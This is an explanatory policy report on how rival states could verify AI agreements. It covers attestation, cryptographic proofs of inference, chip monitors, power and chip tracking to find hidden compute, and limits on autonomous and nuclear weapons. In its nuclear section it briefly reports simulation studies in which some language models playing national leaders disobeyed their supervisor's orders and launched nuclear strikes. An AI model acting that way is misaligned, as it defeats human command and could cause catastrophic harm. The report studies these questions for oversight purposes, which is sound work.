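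All the machines involved, including those in the host's own data centres, would need joint inspection and then continuous monitoring. Few militaries would welcome that, so Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before the military moved them to undisclosed locations. They judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that small, scattered data centres will be able to train large models and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.

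Their optimism depends on governments making that effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls shared computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". The two governments would also have to agree on where to put it. Either could stop sending samples if relations broke down, as Russia and the United States stopped their missile inspections.

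### Proofs that need no trusted machine

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a trusted machine. Physicists borrowed the technique to compare warheads, and cryptographers are now applying it to AI models. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, which works like a hash of the weights. With each answer, it produces a proof that this model turned this input into this output. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights. Breaking open a chip would not help a provider cheat, because a false proof would fail the check whichever machine produced it.

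The obstacle has been the amount of computation required, since the provider has to perform cryptographic work for every elementary step of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the usual overhead at no less than 1,000 times the original computation. They cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needs about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

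The time needed has since fallen sharply. *Sable* (2026) compares recent systems by the time they need per parameter and per token (a word or part of a word). The last column of the table below applies those rates to a 1,000-token exchange with a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token.

| System | Trillionths of a second per parameter and token | Hides the weights? | Time for 1,000 tokens |
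|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 | Yes | 16 minutes |
| FlashProve | 0.56 | Yes | 18 seconds |
| Sable | 0.48–0.75 | No | 15–24 seconds |

The systems ran on different chips, and *Sable* attributes part of its gain to a newer one. At *Sable*'s rates, a service that handled a million such exchanges a day would need roughly 180 to 280 of these newer chips running around the clock to prove them all. If the verifier instead chose 300 at random, one chip could prove them in two hours or less. The provider would have to save the data needed to prove any of the million on request.

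Other designs save time by checking only parts of each calculation. Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to the activity of every artificial neuron in the model. The verifier picks an output neuron, checks that its value follows from the neurons that feed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. This takes milliseconds, whereas a full proof for Llama-2-7B takes 388 seconds. In their experiments, a provider that secretly used a very different model never passed, and the natural ways of forging the neurons' values also failed. These results are weaker than a mathematical guarantee, and the check reveals some information about the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, keeps the weights hidden while proving a sample of the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation.

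Proofs of how a developer trained a model are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that committing to a model's weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving a test passage of 512 tokens takes about two more minutes. Large training runs use trillions of tokens, so a verifier could check only a tiny part of one this way.

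Even if these proofs become easy to produce, each one covers only the answer it comes with. A provider could supply proofs for a million harmless answers without disclosing the rest. Ruling that out requires a complete record of what the chips did, which has to come from the kinds of equipment that proofs were supposed to replace.

### Chips with a built-in monitor

A group of researchers led by James Petrie has proposed a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which a second processor would sit with each AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitor all the instructions and data that pass in and out. It could count how much computing the chip had done, record which data had trained a model, and block work that broke a rule. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

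According to Ansari, Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version is feasible but accept that early ones may have to be less secure. Strong protection against physical tampering could take several years, and nobody has published how much the monitor would slow the chip down. A separate estimate for security features of this kind is that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them and the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread, a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari also warns that governments may not have that long, because they can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

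A chip that can refuse work also raises political objections, because it gives power to whoever writes its rules. Many states would not buy one if Washington wrote them. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from most or all of a group of governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. A device that only kept records would be easier to accept and would still provide the main thing a skeptic needs.

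### How ready are they?

Ansari rated many of these methods in two reviews. The April review covers hardware, and the September one, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), covers the everyday running of AI models.

| Method | Readiness | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Human inspection of data centres | Deployable now | April |
| Attestation with existing commercial chips | Near-term | April |
| Attestation for users of AI services | Near-term, about 2–3 years | September |
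| Attestation that could withstand a hostile state | Needs research | April |
| Proofs of training | Needs research | April |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Needs research | April |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers | Needs research, about 5–10 years | September |

These ratings are one person's judgments. A second rater scored 7 of the 20 methods in the September review, agreeing on 5 and rating the other 2 slightly worse. Neither review rates network recorders like the ones Cankaya and colleagues designed. The rating for zero-knowledge proofs already looks too pessimistic. The September review describes their overhead as orders of magnitude too high for commercial use, but *Sable* reports an overhead 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's.

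The September review found that only companies' product decisions kept them from offering attestation to users of AI services. Google sells the underlying technology to cloud customers but did not offer attestation for its own Gemini models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented any such option. Apple has shown that it can be done, so a skeptic might ask the others why they have not, though attestation may be expensive and would make their services harder to maintain.

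The September review's most important finding is that none of its 20 methods is adequate when a capable state runs the model and wants to cheat, although 15 use technology already in commercial service. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some trusted execution environments, including ones from leading manufacturers. Chip companies designed these environments mainly to protect cloud customers from one another and from prying administrators, and generally do not claim that they can stop a sophisticated physical attack.

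Most companies would find such an attack too expensive and too risky for what they could gain. But a state could put a specialist laboratory to work on its own chips, take as long as it needed and order everyone involved to keep quiet. Ansari is somewhat reassured that attacking chips one at a time does not scale to the thousands that a large training run needs, but surveillance may need only a few hundred. Ansari would settle for chips that show signs of tampering when inspectors examine them later, much as the IAEA relies on seals.

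Rival states may also distrust each other's chip manufacturers. China would have to believe an American company's certificate for an American chip, even though Washington might have ordered the company to help the United States cheat. Relying on two manufacturers, as Apple does, would not help, because Intel, Google and NVIDIA are all American. Americans would have the same doubts about a certificate from Huawei. This is a strong argument for using the network recorder between rival states, because neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

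### The same program, a different purpose

Even if all this equipment worked perfectly, it would prove only which program ran, on what input and with what result. Skeptics often care more about what someone did with the result. A police force could use the same face-matching program, with the same hash and on the same attested chips, to look for a missing child or to list the people at a demonstration. Cankaya and colleagues leave others to decide whether declared work is permitted. Harack and colleagues expect later misuse to remain the main limit on agreements to share AI knowledge or chips.

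Limits on building AI suffer less from this problem because they forbid a kind of computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one simple check. Inspectors would restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that a group could send out text but not the far larger flows of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Without reading any software, a skeptic could then be fairly confident that the data centre was not training a large model, at least until methods of training across slow connections improve. The check would not show whom a model running there was being used to monitor.

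An owner can narrow the gap by building a rule into the program. OpenAI says that its filters scan what Pentagon staff ask its models, but outsiders cannot verify this. With attestation, a congressional committee could have its own experts review the filter, then confirm at any time that this exact version was running in front of the model. The sealed software could also release only a signed weekly count of the requests it had flagged. But the filter would still check the wording of a request, not its purpose.

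A promise not to read people's data can also conflict with a promise to stop them from misusing a model. Apple's design supports its claim that it cannot read customers' requests, but if that is true, it also cannot notice a customer using the service to stalk someone. To make both promises, a company would have to put a misuse filter inside the sealed area and publish the filter's code. Researchers could then confirm that the filter does what the company claims, but people trying to get past it could study the same code.

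## How would outsiders detect AI computing that was never declared?

An owner can prove what every declared data centre did and still run a forbidden project on undeclared compute, meaning chips whose existence or use it has hidden from the verifier. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 20% at hidden ones, anyone planning a violation would choose a hidden site and face a 20% risk of being caught. Raising the detection rate at declared sites to 100% would not change that risk, which is why Baker and colleagues judge a checking system by its weakest part. They add that small violations in several places can amount to a large one.

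A verifier has to rule out secret data centres, unreported work at known ones, and unreported work spread across many small clusters of chips. At a known site, it can compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, estimate how much computing the chips could have done, and subtract the declared work. But a 5% error in that estimate could hide the work of 5,000 chips at a data centre with 100,000. Leading developers use far more than 5,000 chips to train a model, but a surveillance programme might need only a few hundred.

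Small clusters matter because developers are learning to train one model across several data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart imagine splitting a training run that needs 100,000 chips among 20 sites. They think a government determined to break an agreement would accept 30% higher costs. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a model needs. At the rate of improvement they cite, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

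Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten ways of detecting violations by what each requires from others:

| What the methods require | Methods |
|---|---|
| No permission from the suspected state | Satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, power data, customs records, financial intelligence |
| Permission to enter | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
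| Agreed rules on chip design | Tracking chips' locations, automatic reports of forbidden use |

The first group corresponds to national technical means in arms control, though some of its methods fit that label only loosely, because a government can stop its citizens from talking to foreigners and a rival without permission to see power data would have to steal it. The study also covers only limits on developing AI and leaves forbidden uses to later research.

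### Satellites and electricity meters

Satellite images can reveal large data centres because the buildings' cooling equipment is distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This figure comes from one researcher's software, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. It is also hard to tell from satellite images whether a building's computers are doing AI work.

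Power data could help outsiders find smaller sites. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about as much electricity as 20 American homes, day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing time. Utilities already look for such patterns. Illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as a 16-chip cluster. The province's power company compared the electricity it sent down its lines with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

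Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates how many random visits inspectors would need to find clusters they could not identify from power data. A training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the size of the largest in 2024, would need about 131 sites to finish within two years if it were divided among 16-chip clusters. Parshall counts about 235,000 possible locations in the United States. If inspectors visit 2.3% of them over the two years, they have a 97.7% chance of missing any given site. The chance that they miss all 131 is 0.977 to the power of 131, or about 5%.

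Finding one site of a large undeclared run through random visits would take about 2,650 visits a year. American workplace-safety inspectors already make about 30,000. A run one-tenth the size would need only 13 sites, and finding one of them would take about 24,000 visits a year. Random visits are therefore better at exposing large projects than small ones, and they would almost certainly miss a single 16-chip cluster.

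Parshall assumes that the inspectors trust the meters and leaves out electricity generated off the grid. Trusting the meters suits a government looking for a company's undeclared computing on its own territory, but a rival state would be relying on data from the government it suspects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, argues that states could share electricity data more easily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. But a government that would hide a data centre could also alter the data before sharing it.

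### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because tens of thousands of data centres exist but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. A register would list each chip from the factory onwards, owners would report every sale or move, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips at declared sites. Chips missing from a declared site could be evidence of a secret one, even if inspectors didn't know where it was. If 1% of the chips had disappeared, 300 random checks would probably find at least one missing, by the same arithmetic as for sampling a data centre's records.

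But millions of chips are already in use, and no authority has kept a register of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That roughly limits the size of any hidden cluster, but a million chips is a hundred times the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect.

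Customs and sales records are also reliable only if the paperwork behind them is accurate. On December 8, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on behalf of the company Megaspeed conspired to divert servers containing Nvidia's AI chips to China (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the case adds to earlier allegations involving servers made by Super Micro. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false documents were used to move chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars along much the same route.

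No court has yet tested the Megaspeed allegations. Even so, the cases suggest that investigators can reconstruct a chip's journey, though perhaps only after it has arrived. Nobody knows how many shipments they missed. A registry that relied on the same kind of paperwork would have the same weakness unless someone regularly checked the chips' locations against the documents.

Chinese-made chips also make supply records less complete. The case for tracking depends on a few bottlenecks outside China: TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. But Chinese companies such as Huawei also have AI chips made in China, which foreign customs records do not cover. The Epoch AI figures list about 1.1 million chips, one in 18 worldwide, under China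 as a whole, not under individual owners. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign records will cover a smaller share of what it has.

Outsiders would then need access to Chinese factories, which are too large to hide easily. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and number of chip-printing machines. China would want the same access in return, since its officials have little reason to trust American companies' sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

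Chips could also report their own locations. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, as in attestation, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. The result is too coarse to identify a building, but it could show that a chip registered in Malaysia had left the region.

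A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be broken, switched off or somewhere it should not be. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, since another device could then answer in the chip's place. MIRI, which published Scher and Thiergart's work, says in its *Summary* that current chips were not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure location checks are at least two years away and recommend physical inspections until then.

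### People who know

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, suppliers, technicians and engineers, and any of them might reveal it. The Soviet biological weapons programme became known largely through a defector. National intelligence agencies can recruit such people, intercept messages or break into computers without the suspected state's cooperation. Smaller countries could rely on their findings to some extent, since they might trust the United States and China to look hard for each other's violations.

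An intelligence agency often cannot publish its evidence without exposing its source, so everyone else has to take its word. It can also be wrong, as American and British agencies were about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

If the other state permits it, inspectors could interview employees about their work and compare the answers with their employer's declarations. Even an employee who knows of no violation may notice that their own project is missing from the declared list. Employees who intend to lie would have to keep their stories consistent. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

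Interviews can also protect whistleblowers. If all relevant employees must visit an office that the inspectors control, and all visits are equally long, the employer cannot tell who reported something. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, too many to interview, so inspectors would need an independent way to check which employees are relevant. To protect the employer's secrets, both sides would agree in advance on what inspectors may ask. Employees could report improper questions to their own government.

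Rewards could persuade more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million over its misuse of customers' money, and three people who had exposed it later received $83 million. An AI agreement between states would have no such fines to draw on, so governments would have to set money aside. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone else can confirm the allegation, which would discourage invented ones. They also suggest offering asylum. Even a large payment may not tempt someone whose family would stay behind.

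The chance of a leak depends on how many people know about the project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, not counting the people who built the data centres. These numbers are likely to fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Using an existing model to watch citizens takes far fewer people than developing one, and Baker and colleagues doubt that detection methods based on personnel would work well against small projects.

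### Do the layers add up?

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of checks. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, recorders on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. The three human layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They believe that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. They also believe that the human layers protect the technical ones, because a state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need specialists. One academic told them that only a handful of American research groups are very good at such attacks, and that these groups know each other.

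The technical layers still need years of work, so detection would at first have to rely mostly on the human layers. Suppose that three independent methods each catch a violation half the time. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so at least one catches it 87.5% of the time.

That calculation fails if one cause can defeat all three methods. Suppose that 20% of violations involve a group so small and loyal that no method based on people would detect them. To still catch half of all violations, each method must catch 62.5% of the rest. The chance that all three miss is then 20% plus 80% × 0.375³, or about 24%. The table shows how much a clean result should reassure two skeptics, one who initially put the chance of no hidden project at 40% and one who put it at 5%.

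| Violations that escape all three methods for one shared reason | Total missed | Belief after a clean result, from 40% | Belief after a clean result, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 84% | 30% |
| 20% | 24% | 73% | 18% |
| 40% | 40% | 62% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% | 10% |

In the last row, the three methods catch exactly the same violations, so two of them add nothing. With a shared failure rate of 20%, adding a fourth similar method would only reduce the misses from 24% to 22%, and no number of similar methods could bring them below 20%. A method that fails for different reasons would help more, even if it were weaker on its own. Satellite images and power data complement interviews because a small, loyal team can keep a secret from interviewers but can't hide a building's heat or electricity use by staying quiet.

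Several detection methods can also fail together if relations break down, because a government can expel inspectors, end interviews and disconnect sensors on the same day. Its rival would then be left with satellites and spies, so methods that need no permission are worth keeping even when better ones are available.

Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent methods wrongly flags an honest state 5% of the time, at least one will do so about 14% of the time. Rivals would need to agree beforehand on how to respond to an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips, with penalties only if doubts remain.

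## Which limits on military AI could a rival check?

Limits on objects and places would be easier for a rival to check, because even a secret data centre gives off heat and uses electricity. Governments have agreed on hardly any such limits. Most of their promises about military AI concern whether a person or a machine makes a decision, which leaves a rival much less evidence to find.

### What governments have promised

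The most detailed rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles the appropriate level may be very low. The directive does not require a human to approve each attack, though people often describe it that way. Senior officials must approve most new weapons of this kind before development and again before troops use them, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

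OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version, which the Pentagon can rewrite without anyone's consent. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change to congressional committees, but only within 30 days after making it, and to report to them each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed. A rival would therefore learn of a change only if somebody made it public.

The 2023 Political Declaration is an American text on military AI that China and Russia have not joined. States that have endorsed it accept that militaries should use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control" and should be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration gives them no way to check on one another. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) notes that China had already responded with its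 own Global AI Initiative when the endorsers first met in March 2024.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also stressed the need for prudence in developing military AI. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the agreement did not come from any worry that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons (The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)).

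Support for broader principles has since weakened. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, and Reuters reported that only 35 endorsed its 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed. China did not, and neither did the United States, which had backed the previous summit's document in 2024. The signatories agreed to share information about their oversight of military AI only where national security allows.

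On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

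The drafters will have to define autonomy. Shoker and colleagues point out that it is a matter of degree and has no agreed definition. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower one at the Geneva talks, which counts a weapon only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it and keep nearly everything the Pentagon calls autonomous.

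### What the US–Chinese talks have produced

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risks, about six months after Biden and Xi agreed to the talks. According to *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), the Americans wanted to talk about misuse of AI and the Chinese about US export controls. Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but there was no second one.

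China announced a new dialogue on AI with the United States after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, but gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement when the Washington think tank CSIS wrote *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

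Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed the dialogue, promised another round in November and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements side by side. The two are almost identical, except that the White House replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

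The incident channel is still mostly an idea. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. Seven weeks later, the governments still had not said which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

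Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was the main source of expectations for the November round. In a speech on November 10, he said the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgment (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary of the plan did not list those topics. As of November 17, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange.

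The known result is an understanding between the two presidents, of which Bessent has given the fullest account. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These statements describe different limits. If the rule covers any military decision, a drone may not choose even a single truck as a target by itself. If it covers only the launch of major operations, a president could order an invasion and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. "Involved" is also a weak word, since a person can be involved in a decision that a machine makes.

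The official Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention an agreement about weapons. Neither account describes a separate session of the officials' dialogue or any way of checking what the presidents agreed. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

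A state that planned to use AI freely in war could accept Bessent's narrowest version without changing its plans, because generals and presidents do not intend to let software start a war. A rival would therefore learn little from the state's acceptance. The exchange may still be useful if officials then define "major" and "involved", since anyone who later accused a state of cheating would need those definitions.

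### Can anyone see whether a weapon is autonomous?

Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by the neutrons that escaped through its canister. Autonomy has no such signature, because it may be only a software setting. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself or wait for a sailor's permission, and it looks the same in either mode. The crew could change the setting after an inspector confirmed it. Removing the autonomous software would not help for long, since an update could put it back.

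Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at an American national laboratory, argue that arms control is unprepared for military AI, mainly because they see no equivalent for AI of the physical measurements behind past treaties. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and conclude that AI researchers have to help invent new ways of checking compliance. Their argument is stronger for limits on how a model will behave than for limits on how many uncrewed ships a navy has, because counting ships doesn't require understanding their software.

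Even after an attack, a rival may be unable to tell whether a person or the weapon chose the target. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer said that an operator always selects the target. The panel did not establish whether the drones had selected anyone on their own, and it could not have done so from wreckage alone.

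A rival can sometimes find evidence that a weapon is autonomous, though. Suppose an army jams every radio signal over a battlefield and the enemy's drones keep chasing moving vehicles. Unless the drones trail a fibre-optic cable, as many in Ukraine do, they must be steering themselves. Evidence that a weapon is not autonomous is harder to get, because a drone that stops when its link fails may have an autonomous mode that is switched off.

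Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way round this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), which proposes checking individual attacks instead of inspecting the weapon. Whenever a weapon fired, its owner would store a record of what the operator saw and did, and send a hash of the record to an international body. If someone later questioned a strike, the owner would hand over only the record of that strike, and investigators would check it against the hash, as with the recorders proposed for data centres.

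People who have been attacked know that it happened and can ask for the record of the strike, so investigators would not have to spot what is missing from a list, as they would with data centres. A state that never made a record would have to explain why. If 2% of an army's strikes had no human decision behind them and investigators asked about 100 strikes at random, the chance that the sample would include at least one such strike is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

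Honest armies would also lose some records. If they lost 1% of them to crashes and enemy fire, investigators who asked for 100 records would have a 63% chance of finding at least one missing. The rules would have to allow some rate of loss, so a careful cheat would try to stay under it. A cheat could also forge records as it created them, using software to approve each strike in an officer's name. Investigators would therefore want video of the officer, and they would have to trust the camera.

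The records could also show that a human approved every strike even if the people approving them gave each one little thought. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed in Gaza by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the account. Time stamps in a sealed record would reveal such haste, and a treaty could set a minimum review time. No army has agreed to such a system, and few would hand over records in the middle of a war, because the same files could be evidence of war crimes. Joining would therefore be a fairly good signal that an army is careful, since a lawless army would risk more by doing so.

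Inspecting the weapon's own computer would be more direct, but Harack and colleagues, who were fairly optimistic about checking data centres, judge that rules for AI on mobile weapons face severe political obstacles. One obstacle is that an inspector who learned how a drone recognises tanks would also learn how to disguise them.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

AI could affect a nuclear decision well before anyone decides to launch. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Biden and Xi's statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow either country to give Petrov's job to software as long as a person then chose whether to fire.

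In 2022 the United States, Britain and France went further, promising to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Informing includes warning. The first draft of the Political Declaration repeated the promise in February 2023, but the version that other states endorsed that November left it out.

The difference matters in practice. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its sensors and commanders relies on AI to sort incoming information, and Fujimoto and Benz note that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to include nuclear command and communications. They also describe experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study tended to escalate. In a later study of 12 models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Those models date from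 2023 to 2025, and a role-play may not predict how a system would behave in a real command post. But a president with ten minutes to decide would depend heavily on whatever system had summarised the warnings.

A rival could observe almost nothing about whether humans control the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which could send launch orders to its missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. The public learned about it only in 1993. Most accounts say that a few officers in a bunker would have made the final decision, but outsiders know this from former Soviet officials, not from their own observation.

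The promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons may be true, because leaders do not want to lose control of their own weapons. That incentive is better evidence than the Lima statement. The incentive weakens when a government fears that a first strike could destroy it before it can respond, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. A skeptic should therefore trust the promise less in a crisis.

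In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A rival can read that statute and would notice a repeal, though it could not see a secret exception.

Governments could also promise measures that make a human decision physically necessary. If a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles, people have to fetch and fit them before software could launch a nuclear strike, and satellites might see the trucks carrying them. China long kept most of its warheads this way, although American officials believe it has begun loading missiles in silos. Separate storage is a large sacrifice, because an enemy might destroy the weapons before crews could assemble them. Accepting that risk signals commitment much more strongly than a sentence in a summit statement does.

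States could also ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. *AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2021) proposed something like this. A rival cannot see who controls a submarine's launch procedure, but it can often learn whether a type of vehicle has room for a crew. The ban would also restrict weapons that some states want. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead, so others would learn more from its refusal to sign than from its agreement to keep humans in control.

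### Limits on what a rival can see

Governments have sometimes changed weapons so that satellites could tell them apart. The SALT II treaty of 1979 required the United States and the Soviet Union to make bombers that carried cruise missiles look different from those that did not. The US Air Force added rounded fairings where the wings of its missile-carrying B-52s met the body. States could similarly mark autonomous vehicles, as Horowitz and Scharre also suggest. A mark would help a ship's captain guess how an approaching vessel might behave. It would not prove restraint, because a state could secretly leave the mark off, whereas the Air Force could not easily hide a missile-carrying B-52 that lacked the fairings.

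A rival could check a limit on the number of large uncrewed weapons, because satellites can find uncrewed warships in harbour and large drones at airfields. Satellites cannot count small drones, which fit in crates and are made in huge numbers (Ukraine says it made more than two million in 2024). A limit on numbers would also have to cover every uncrewed weapon of a certain size, because a rival could not tell which were autonomous. Many armies would refuse, because they would have to give up remotely piloted drones that the limit was not meant to restrict.

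Limits on where weapons may go have a better record. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and weapons tests on a whole continent, and the governments that run it may send observers to any station at any time. Inspectors do not have to decide what a weapon is for, because no weapons are allowed there. Rivals could agree to keep armed uncrewed ships and aircraft out of a strip of sea between them, and each could watch the strip with its own radar. The rule would apply whether or not a craft was autonomous, so neither side would have to settle that question, which is the hardest one to check. It would protect against accidental clashes in that strip but would not limit autonomous weapons elsewhere.

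Test areas are less promising. Testing a swarm of drones requires a large open range, which satellites can watch, but developers can train the software in simulation and test it on a few drones at a time. Observers can learn more from exercises, because an army has to practise the way it means to fight. If a crew operates every drone in an exercise, observers learn that the army can still fight with human operators, though they cannot rule out that it can also fight without them.

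| Limit | What a rival could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides on nuclear use | Storage sites, some exercises, published law | Software that screens warnings or suggests responses |
| Human judgment over autonomous weapons | The published rule and the weapon's outside | The setting in use |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles | Types of vehicle, bases, many tests | A few vehicles in hidden storage |
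| No armed uncrewed craft in an agreed zone | Ships and large aircraft that enter | Small drones and most underwater craft |
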